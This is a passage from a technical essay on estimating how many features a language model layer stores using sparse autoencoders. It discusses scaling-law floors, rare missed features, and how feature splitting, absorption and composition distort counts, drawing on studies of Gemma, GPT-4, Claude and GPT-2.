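The term with M is a constant, so a fit would absorb it into the floor. Up to n = M, the loss follows the same kind of curve whatever M is. If the Gemma layer had exactly 10 million features, its loss would follow the fitted curve down to 0.202 at 10 million latents and then stop falling. If it had a billion, the loss would keep falling to about 0.190. Both layers would give the same measurements at all seven trained widths, because the widest dictionary has only about a million latents. Under these assumptions, a researcher can learn M only by training a dictionary wider than M.

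Widening the autoencoder can also lower the loss without capturing new features. Gao and colleagues note that comparing reconstruction errors at different widths isn't quite fair, because a wider dictionary is a looser information bottleneck. The choice of which latents are active carries information about the input, and picking 60 latents out of a million instead of 60 out of 16,000 conveys about 6 more bits per latent, or about 360 more bits per activation vector. The autoencoder can use those bits to describe the vector more precisely, whether or not the additional latents match anything the network uses.

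### What the floor may consist of

Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain a spectrum of more and less structured components, and that the less structured ones have exponents closer to zero. Pure noise would be the least structured, so they trained autoencoders with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, the same dimension as GPT-2 small's layers. The width exponent was about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on real GPT-2 small activations.

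Halving the loss takes about 14 times as many latents with an exponent of −0.26, and about 34 million times as many with −0.04. Across the 64-fold range of widths in the Gemma data, a component that behaved like the Gaussian vectors would shrink by only 15%, so someone fitting the curve could easily mistake it for a constant. This control shows that noise would produce something that looks like a floor, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand where the floor comes from.

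Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error, x − x̂. They fitted a linear map to predict this error from the original activation vector x. Across the layers, widths and sparsity levels that they compared in detail on the Gemma 2 models, the best map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. They take this to mean that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activations.

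On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the error that no linear map could predict stayed at about 0.122 of the total variance at every width. Combined with the fitted curve, this splits the loss into three parts:

| Part of the loss | At 16,384 latents | At 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Linearly predictable part of the floor | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 |
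| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 |

So at a million latents, by this fit, only about 15% of the remaining error is of the kind that more width would remove.

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. The autoencoder's error then has three sources: features it hasn't learned, the dense component, and mistakes it introduces by learning directions and strengths imperfectly. They hypothesize that the linearly predictable error comes mostly from missing features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from the autoencoder's own mistakes. If so, the 0.122 is weak evidence about M, because most of it doesn't come from features that a wider dictionary could learn.

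Some of Engels and colleagues' evidence comes from the length of the error vector. The squared length of a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should be close to a linear function of the activations. A linear function explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the full error's squared length, as would be expected if the error were made of unlearned features. It explained notably less for the nonlinear part of the error than for the linear part. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from a 16,000-latent dictionary. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part could still contain some features.

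A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with a slower search for good latent activations reduced the total loss by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error.

The method for splitting the error has been less reliable on synthetic data. When Engels and colleagues treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as the true activations and added known amounts of noise, the method's estimates of the dense component and the introduced mistakes had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, respectively, with the added noise. But the method failed on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without added noise, the nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features, when it should have stayed constant. Engels and colleagues suggest that random directions are a poor model of real activations. This may be right, in which case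 the method depends on structure in the activations that nobody has fully described.

The nonlinear error also increases downstream loss. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced this loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Discarding it would mean discarding something that Gemma uses to predict text.

Other explanations concern the features themselves. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives two reasons why autoencoders might miss structure: there may be an extraordinary number of very rare features, or the autoencoder may make wrong assumptions about the form that features take. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) argues for a version of the second, in which activations lie on curved surfaces that a few straight directions can only approximate.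 Very rare features would add to the count M, while noise would not. For a curved surface, it is unclear what the count should be.

### What a fitted floor does not prove

The floor is an extrapolation, and different fits to the same layer can give different values. Besides the joint law for fully trained autoencoders, Gao and colleagues fitted the best loss achievable with a given amount of computation C on the same GPT-4 layer, and found 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084). Its floor of 0.09 is about half the 0.199 and 0.177 that the joint law gives at k = 32 and k = 128. The joint law gives a floor as low as 0.09 only at k above 300,000, far outside the small-k range where it applies, so at least one of the two fits must have the wrong floor.

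The choice of formula matters as much. A power law without a floor passes through both ends of the Gemma curve, at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, if its exponent is 0.084 instead of 0.317. Between those ends, the two curves differ by at most about 0.011. But the one without a floor reaches a loss of 0.186 at about 7.5 million latents, or 2,100 per dimension, while the one with a floor does not reach it at any finite width. Researchers can probably distinguish the two within the trained range by measuring carefully, and in Gao and colleagues' data the version with a floor fitted better. But a better fit there doesn't establish which formula holds at widths nobody has trained.

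At a fixed sparsity level, the law has three unknowns, A, a and B, so a fit needs at least three widths to determine the floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the floor at only six of the 68 layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, because *Gemma Scope* has only two widths for most layers. They caution that a fit without a floor understates the exponent whenever a real floor exists, as in the drop from 0.317 to 0.084.

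Some of the flattening may come from undertraining the wider dictionaries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B were trained on 4 billion tokens at 16,000 latents and 16 billion at a million latents, which is 4 times as many tokens for 64 times as many latents. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, 64 times as many latents would need about 15 times as many tokens. If the widest Gemma dictionaries are undertrained, their losses are too high, and a curve fitted through them will level off too early.

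Finally, a dictionary of unlimited width could reach zero loss, as the k = 1 example shows, although this could take an astronomical number of latents. A fitted floor is therefore not the lowest possible loss. Zaher and colleagues measured the error of finite dictionaries and leave open whether it would persist at infinite width for real models. The table of widths has no entry for 0.186 because of the formula, and the missing entry does not imply that the layer stores infinitely many features.

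## Rare features that a dictionary misses

Missing a feature that is active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to an autoencoder's average loss, because it raises the loss only on that token. If most of a layer's features are this rare, a dictionary can reach a low loss without them, and its width will underestimate M.

### A model in which frequent features come first

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model how a sparse autoencoder divides its latents among features. In the simplest version, feature i is active at strength 1 on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and absent otherwise. Each time a feature without a latent is active, it adds 1 to the loss. If the feature has a latent, the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty λ is added. A second latent for the same feature doesn't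 lower the loss any further. Giving feature i its first latent therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when the n latents represent the n most frequent features.

If the frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), with α above zero and infinitely many features, the same sum as in the previous section shows that the loss falls as n^(−α) towards a constant. That constant is the penalty on the features themselves. A power law in the frequencies is therefore enough to produce a power law in the loss.

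As an example, take a million features with pᵢ = 0.5 · i^(−1.5), so that α is 0.5. The most common feature is active on half of all tokens, the 10,000th on one token in 2 million, and the last on one in 2 billion. Leaving out the penalty, the reconstruction error falls as follows:

| Latents | Share of features found | Error, relative to an empty dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
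| 10,000 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

On linear axes this curve looks flat from about 1,000 latents onwards, and a researcher who estimated M from that point would get a number 1,000 times too low. The effect is weaker for smaller α. With α = 0.317, the exponent of the Gemma fit, a dictionary with 1% of the features would still leave 3.5% of the error.

Counting dead latents would not expose the mistake. A sample of 10 million tokens, the usual size for that test, contains the 100,000th feature 0.16 times on average. A perfect latent for that feature would have an 85% chance of never activating in that sample, so the researcher would probably label it dead.

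The model assumes that each feature has its own perpendicular part of activation space, which is impossible when M exceeds d. Michaud and colleagues accept this for convenience. The model also assumes that all features have the same strength. If strengths differ, a feature's contribution is its frequency times its squared strength, so a feature that is ten times rarer but four times stronger would rank ahead of the more common one.

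### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence that real dictionaries behave roughly like this comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. That leaves about 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the widest autoencoder had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. All three explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

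Some of the additional latents represented things that the narrower dictionary lacked. For example, the two wider dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related to earthquakes among the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary.

To measure coverage, the researchers gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on its last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the widest dictionary.

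Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In each of the three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. After they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the probability of having a latent followed approximately the same S-shaped curve in all three.

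By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion live latents. The training data would have to grow as well. If a feature must occur some fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it, the number of tokens needed is proportional to the number of features. Gao and colleagues found slower growth on GPT-4, n^0.65, but they measured how long the loss took to converge, and it can converge before the autoencoder learns the rarest features.

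The rule fits the allocation model only loosely. If a dictionary of n live latents holds the n most frequent concepts, a threshold near 1/n means that the n-th concept has a frequency of about 1/n. This is Zipf's law, a common pattern in word counts, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that it may explain their result. But it corresponds to α = 0, where the model's loss falls with the logarithm of n instead of as a power of n, and the loss curves on GPT-4 and Gemma have exponents well above zero. The two could be consistent if rarer features are also weaker, or if word counts are a poor measure of how often a feature is active, as they clearly are for the element lead.

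The number of live latents may also depend on the test for dead ones. A concept at the widest dictionary's threshold, one in 12 million, would appear less than once on average in Templeton and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens. Some of the 22 million "dead" latents could therefore have detected very rare concepts. However, the researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, which suggests they saw most of them as a training failure.

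Anthropic's researchers did not estimate M, the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. Outsiders could not calculate features per dimension, because Anthropic did not publish d. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guessed 12,000 dimensions, by analogy with GPT-3, which makes the three expansion factors 83, 333 and 2,833. A guess of 8,200 dimensions, combined with the idea that the number of things a model can know grows quadratically with d, gave about 67 million features. That figure is 8,200 squared and does not rely on any measurement of Claude.

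### Do dictionaries really learn the most frequent features?

On synthetic data, where the features are known, frequency affects which features an autoencoder recovers, but recovery does not strictly follow the order of frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on features of varying frequency, the autoencoders recovered only a minority of the features, although they had enough latents for all of them. The recovered features were the most frequent ones, as the model predicts.

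They may have missed the rest partly because they learn rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* shows that, for an isolated feature, the average update to the decoder is proportional to the feature's frequency. In the example with a million features, the 10,000th would get updates a million times smaller than the first for the same error. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this factor.

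Latents in a dictionary that is too narrow may also detect the most frequent features imperfectly. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs. Some features tended to occur together, and some could be active only when a more general one was, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on this data. If the allocation model were right, each latent would detect one of the 4,096 most frequent features. The best autoencoder design reached an average F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect) of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels for those 4,096 features reached 0.97.

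Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap partly to mixing, where an autoencoder with too few latents can lower its error by blending features that often occur together into one latent. When they strengthened the correlations between features, the autoencoders explained more of the variance, but their latents detected features slightly less well. Mixing also makes the undercount worse.

Which features a dictionary of a given width misses also depends on its training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from a general-purpose dictionary of 16,384 latents for a small Gemma model and continued its training on 13.9 million tokens of web text selected for similarity to a small sample of physics papers. They compared it with a copy trained further on unselected web text. The specialized dictionary had latents associated with a clearly higher share of the rare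 words in physics papers, many of them physics terms. Both dictionaries had the same width, so the specialized one found rare features without the billion latents that the frequency rule seems to require, because those features were less rare in its training text. The frequencies in the allocation model therefore depend on the text as well as the network.

A sparse autoencoder's loss can level off while its latents are still changing with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions generally preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but most latents still had no close match in the reference. For one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, the share with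 a close match was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. A close match required a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. A 100% match should not be expected, because the reference is only another autoencoder, and earlier work had found that even two autoencoders trained on identical data learn substantially different latents. The comparison also did not separate rare latents from common ones.

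Coverage tests have a bias in the other direction, because a wider dictionary has more latents that might match a concept by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored how well latents matched labelled concepts in images, and the scores of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily as its width went from 128 to 4,096. Templeton and colleagues' test is probably less affected, since it looked at five latents per concept at every width, but chance could still explain some of the rise in coverage with width.

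### The dark matter argument

In July 2024, Chris Olah argued in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, that the missing features might far outnumber the known ones. The widest Claude dictionary, which had 13 million live features by the note's count, had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods. Claude also knew about the city's small coffee shops and could answer questions about its street intersections, and each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. That suggests at least 100 times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. If the same ratio held across the whole dictionary, there would be more than a billion features.

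Olah saw similar hints in Claude, which could identify him even though the dictionary was far from having a "Chris Olah" feature. Networks might also have features for passages they have memorized, and these could be numerous and extremely rare. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first, and suggested that the rarest features may stay out of reach unless the method becomes far more efficient. Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" in a different sense, for the variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained. A dictionary can miss many rare features and still leave little variance unexplained, since in the example above 99% of the features account for 0.7% of the error.

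The argument's weak step is the inference that a network that knows about something has a feature for it. An intersection is a pair of streets, and a network with 1,000 street features could represent any of 499,500 pairs by activating two of them. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about concepts missing from their dictionary: a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for New York State together would specify New York City. A missing latent for a London borough could therefore mean that the dictionary is too narrow, or that the layer has no such feature. Coffee shops are harder to explain this way, because a shop's name and address don't follow from its neighborhood. But the network might retrieve those facts in another layer, or store them as combinations of features that no one has thought of. So the San Francisco argument is good evidence that Claude's knowledge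 is much finer-grained than the dictionary, but weaker evidence about M.

### Estimating M from a frequency law

If feature frequencies follow a regular law, it might seem possible to measure the law on the features that a dictionary does find and extend it to the rest. Suppose that the 10-millionth feature has a frequency of one in 10 million, roughly where the widest Claude dictionary stood, and that frequencies keep falling as i^(−(1+α)). A power law never reaches zero, so it has no last feature. The researcher has to add a cutoff, a frequency p_min below which the network stores nothing, and M is then the rank at which the law reaches the cutoff:

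M = 10⁷ · (10⁻⁷ / p_min)^(1/(1+α))

| α | Cutoff at one in a billion tokens | Cutoff at one in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 0.07 | 740 million | 470 billion |
| 0.34 | 310 million | 54 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, mostly because of the cutoff, which can't be inferred from the known features. If networks do store features for memorized passages, the cutoff could be very low.

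The exponent α is also uncertain. In the table, α = 0 corresponds to Zipf's law, and the other two values come from a method that Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative. If features are the units that language models acquire one by one as they grow, then a model's own prediction loss should fall with its size as a power law with exponent α. Published values of that exponent include 0.07 and 0.34.

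Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate α by sorting the latents of two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries by frequency. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, the slope in their model is −(1+α), so these measurements would give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. With a negative α, the sum of the frequencies, which is the average number of features active on a token, increases without limit as M grows. The law would therefore have to steepen or stop somewhere beyond the latents they measured.

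Latent frequencies are a questionable guide to feature frequencies. The sparsity level k is the average number of active latents, which equals the sum of their frequencies, so a researcher who chooses k also fixes the total of the frequencies that the law is supposed to explain. Michaud and colleagues add that a latent's frequency can differ from a feature's when latents represent combinations of features or when one latent activates in place of another on some inputs.

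Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a habitat from a limited sample. They can use the Good–Turing estimator, which makes no assumption about how abundance is distributed across species. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* derives this estimator, which uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the combined abundance of all unseen species. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, extend it to samples that each contain several features, as a token does. The number of features seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples, approximates how many new features the next sample will contain.

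If a perfect feature detector found 500,000 features that occurred exactly once in 10 million tokens, the next token would reveal 0.05 new features on average. Either 50 million features with a frequency of one in a billion or 50 billion with a frequency of one in a trillion would produce this result. Counting the features seen exactly twice would distinguish these cases, because about 2,500 would be expected in the first and two or three in the second. But that count could give only a lower bound on M, since a billion further features with a frequency of one in 10¹⁸ would almost certainly not appear in the sample.

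## Feature splitting, absorption and merged concepts

A dictionary that misses rare features makes M look too small. A wide dictionary can make M look too large, because some of its extra latents cover only part of what one latent covered in a narrower dictionary, or a combination of features that the dictionary already has.

### How one latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. One of their examples was base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The narrowest dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every base64 token. The middle one had three, and the widest had many more.

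Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart because one preferred letters and the other digits. Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of the third until they noticed that it responded to a token that decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 that encodes readable text. The digit latent predicted much the same next tokens as the letter latent, except that it made another digit less likely. The researchers attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighboring digits into one token.

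The word "the" split in a similar way. A latent in the narrowest dictionary was active on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The widest of the three had separate latents for "the" in writing about machine learning (predicting "dataset" and "classifier"), abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and gravitation ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). Bricken and colleagues eventually saw hundreds of latents for "the".

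Splitting doesn't produce a tidy family tree, though. Some latents in a wider dictionary combine parts of several latents from a narrower one.

### Two readings of the finer latents

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that a dictionary of unlimited width would return. Many of these features would lie in tight clusters with similar directions, and a narrow dictionary would summarize each cluster with one latent. If this is right, splitting brings the width closer to M.

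On the other reading, the layer stores a smaller number of general features, such as "the" and "topology", and a wide dictionary has latents for their combinations because training rewards sparsity. In that case, splitting moves the width further from M. If a layer has one feature for each of 100 common words and one for each of 1,000 topics, it stores 1,100 features, but a dictionary with a latent for every pair of word and topic has 100,000 latents.

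Bricken and colleagues had two reasons to think that networks themselves store some of the combinations. The first depends on their model having a single layer of neurons, whose output adds directly to the score of each possible next token. If "the" and "physics" were separate features, their contributions would add up, and physics words that can't follow "the" would get a boost too. A feature for the pair can raise the scores of physics nouns alone. This argument is weaker for deep networks, where later layers can work out the combination.

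The second reason is that many latents in the narrowest dictionary were active on a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, in every context. Representing such a feature in this layer would be of little use, since the network can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without the layer. In wider dictionaries, these latents split into several that were active on "P" in different contexts, which would be useful for the layer to represent. But Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their L1 penalty might be pushing the dictionary too far towards combinations.

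### Why sparsity rewards merging

Take a parent feature, "this word starts with S", and a child feature, "this is the word *short*". The child is never active without the parent. Give them perpendicular directions g₁ and g₂ of length 1, and let each have strength 1 when it is present. On the word "short", the activation vector is g₁ + g₂. As with two features that always occur together, one merged latent can rebuild this sum exactly, and so can two separate ones:

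| Latents active on "short" | Total activation (L1) | Number active (L0) |
|---|---|---|
| One for g₁ and one for g₂, each at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One pointing halfway between g₁ and g₂, at 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The merged latent has a lower sparsity penalty by either measure. It does not fit a word like "sand", which has only the parent feature, so the dictionary also needs a latent for g₁ that switches off on "short". The encoder can do this by reading x along g₁ − g₂, which gives 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". The dictionary then has one latent for "starts with S, unless the word is *short*" and another for "*short*, including its S". Together they reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent per input.

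Training can reach this arrangement gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a family of dictionaries in which a share δ of the parent has moved into the child's latent. The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. With decoder directions of length 1, the total activation on "short" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 when δ = 0, 1.62 when δ = 0.5 and 1.41 when δ = 1. The L1 penalty therefore falls along the whole path. The number of active latents stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, when it drops to 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this is only one path through the possible dictionaries, so it does not prove that the best dictionary merges its features.

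TopK training also encourages merging. If only 32 latents can be active on an input, merging two of them lets another latent activate, which improves the reconstruction.

### Absorption, splitting and composition

The effect of merging on the count depends on how the features occur together. The "short" case is an example of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature because a more specific latent activates instead. The count is still right, because there are two features and two latents.

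If a parent feature never occurs without one of its children, the parent's latent can disappear. Suppose the only punctuation marks were commas, periods and question marks, and the layer stored four features, one for punctuation and one for each kind. Three latents, each with the punctuation direction mixed in, would reconstruct every input with one active latent. This is complete feature splitting, and the width is one less than the number of features.

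Composition is the merging of features that vary independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

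| Outcome | Features stored | Latents in the sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption: "starts with S" and "*short*" | 2 | 2 |
| Complete splitting: punctuation and three kinds of it | 4 | 3 |
| Composition: three colors and three shapes | 6 | 9 |
| Composition: ten colors and ten shapes | 20 | 100 |

So composition is the main reason why width can overcount. The number of features grows by addition and the number of combinations by multiplication.

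The activations alone do not determine which count is right. If every object has one of three colors and one of three shapes, six perpendicular features generate the same activation vectors as nine features with overlapping directions, one for each combination of color and shape. A researcher who prefers few active latents will choose nine, and one who prefers a small dictionary will choose six. The punctuation example has the same ambiguity between four features and three.

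Composition can also use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, so both are active on 1%, and a dictionary has a latent for each and one to spare. With the L1 loss and λ = 0.2, using the spare latent for the pair lowers the loss by 0.107 when both features are active. Using it for a third feature of strength 1 that the dictionary lacks lowers the loss by 0.81 when that feature is active. Using it for the pair therefore lowers the average loss more if the third feature is active on fewer than about 0.13% of inputs.

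Michaud and colleagues' allocation model leaves this out because it assumes that a second latent for the same feature never lowers the loss. If latents can represent combinations of features, a wide dictionary can represent common features several times and still miss rare ones, so its width may overestimate or underestimate M.

### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and first produced it in a toy setting. They placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents, one per feature. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 could be active only alongside feature 0. Although the autoencoder still had one latent per feature, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding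 whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on part of feature 0's direction.

They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the correct answer is always known. In one *Gemma Scope* dictionary with 16,384 latents, one latent tracked words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although Gemma can spell that word and a simple classifier trained on the activations gets it right. A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

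That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" information as the main latent. Switching it off greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the classifier's. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the first-letter information Gemma used.

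Every language model autoencoder Chanin and colleagues tested had some absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. The exact rates are less certain. The test counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest, so Chanin and colleagues think it misses some. Shi and colleagues note that it relies on three thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the network has moved the letter information to another token.

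*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows how latents change with width in a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent.

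Absorption by itself need not inflate the count, as the "short" example shows, but it makes an inflated count harder to correct. A researcher might use the similarity of latents' directions to group those that share a concept, then count each group once. At a cosine similarity of 0.12, the "short" latent would not join the "starts with S" group, even though it partly represents the same concept.

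Some splitting is harmless. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Both latents are easy to identify, and a researcher could reasonably count them as one feature or two.

The number of latents per concept also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Bussmann and colleagues compared autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active on each token. A standard BatchTopK autoencoder needed three latents on average to capture each first letter, and its absorption rate was 0.49. Another was trained so that its first few thousand latents also had to reconstruct the input on their own. It needed one latent per letter, and its absorption rate was 0.05. The layer, width and sparsity were the same for both, so the standard autoencoder's extra latents per letter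 came at least partly from its training objective.

### Splitting without finer features

Splitting can also occur when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents at every L1 penalty up to about 7.

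A defender of the width argument could reply that this data breaks premise 1. Most of the variation in a round cloud is noise around its center, not a sparse sum of features, and extra latents help by fitting that noise. But researchers can't check premise 1 on a real layer, and the floor in the scaling laws suggests that real activations may also contain a non-sparse component.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves conditions that the best L1 dictionary must meet, one of which is that no latent is active only while another is active. Independent features can meet this condition, and so can mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish". A parent and its child can't, because the child is active only alongside its parent. The best L1 dictionary therefore has to split or absorb a hierarchy, however the network represents it. If a narrow dictionary has a base64 latent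 and a wider one instead has latents for letters and digits in base64, this doesn't show whether the network also has a general base64 feature.

These results describe the dictionaries with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic nested features and checked whether each dictionary recovered, merged or split them. In 200 training runs, none recovered all the features, and none merged them as the theory predicts. The reconstructions were almost perfect, but few latents matched a feature. By contrast, Chanin and colleagues' toy autoencoder, with four features and four latents, absorbed the parent feature cleanly. If large autoencoders behave more like those 200 runs, finding the merged latents and separating them would not recover M, because many latents would match neither a feature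 nor a neat combination of features.

### Sorting the latents of a wider dictionary

For a real layer, nobody knows which latents are merged, but researchers can compare dictionaries of different widths. Bussmann and Leask, working with Neel Nanda, did this in an Alignment Forum post, using eight dictionaries trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The narrowest had 768 latents, the same as the layer's dimension, and each successive dictionary was twice as wide, up to 98,304.

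They compared each latent in a wider dictionary with the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. If the cosine similarity was above 0.7, they classed the latent as a "reconstruction feature", meaning a refinement of something the narrower dictionary already had. Otherwise they classed it as novel. To check these classes, they used a procedure called stitching, in which they added latents from the wider dictionary to the narrower one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a latent with new information should reduce the error, while adding one that repeats existing information should increase it because the combined dictionary counts that information twice.

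Going from 768 to 1,536 latents gave these results:

| Class | Latents | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Refinement | 879 | 281 | 598 |

For example, a novel latent for the phrase "make sure" had no close match in the narrower dictionary, where the most similar latent (cosine similarity 0.35) responded to words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower dictionary reduced the error by almost 10%, while replacing that dictionary with the wider one reduced it by about 18%. The novel latents therefore account for roughly half of the improvement, although adding them also raised the number of active latents.

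Bussmann and Leask summarize their results as about 35% novel latents and 65% similar ones, and later papers repeat that only a third of the latents are new when the width doubles. In this pair, the novel share was 43%.

Neither figure means that most of the extra latents are redundant. If every latent in the narrower dictionary survived unchanged, half of the latents in the wider one would have a match and the other half would be novel, even with no splitting. In this pair, 879 latents in the wider dictionary matched one of the original 768, so splitting has to account for only 111 of the 1,536. The true number may be larger, because some of the original latents may have disappeared.

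Another experiment in the same post comes closer to counting latents without duplicates. Bussmann and Leask started with the narrowest dictionary and went through the wider ones in order, adding only latents whose similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7.

| Widest dictionary included | Latents collected | Share of that width |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,425 | 93% |
| 12,288 | 10,485 | 85% |
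| 49,152 | About 40,000 | 82% |

The collection grew almost as fast as the width, with no sign of levelling off. If near-duplicates were the only problem, the width would overstate the number of distinct latents by only about a fifth at 49,152 latents. The width would still not give M, because new latents kept appearing as the width grew.

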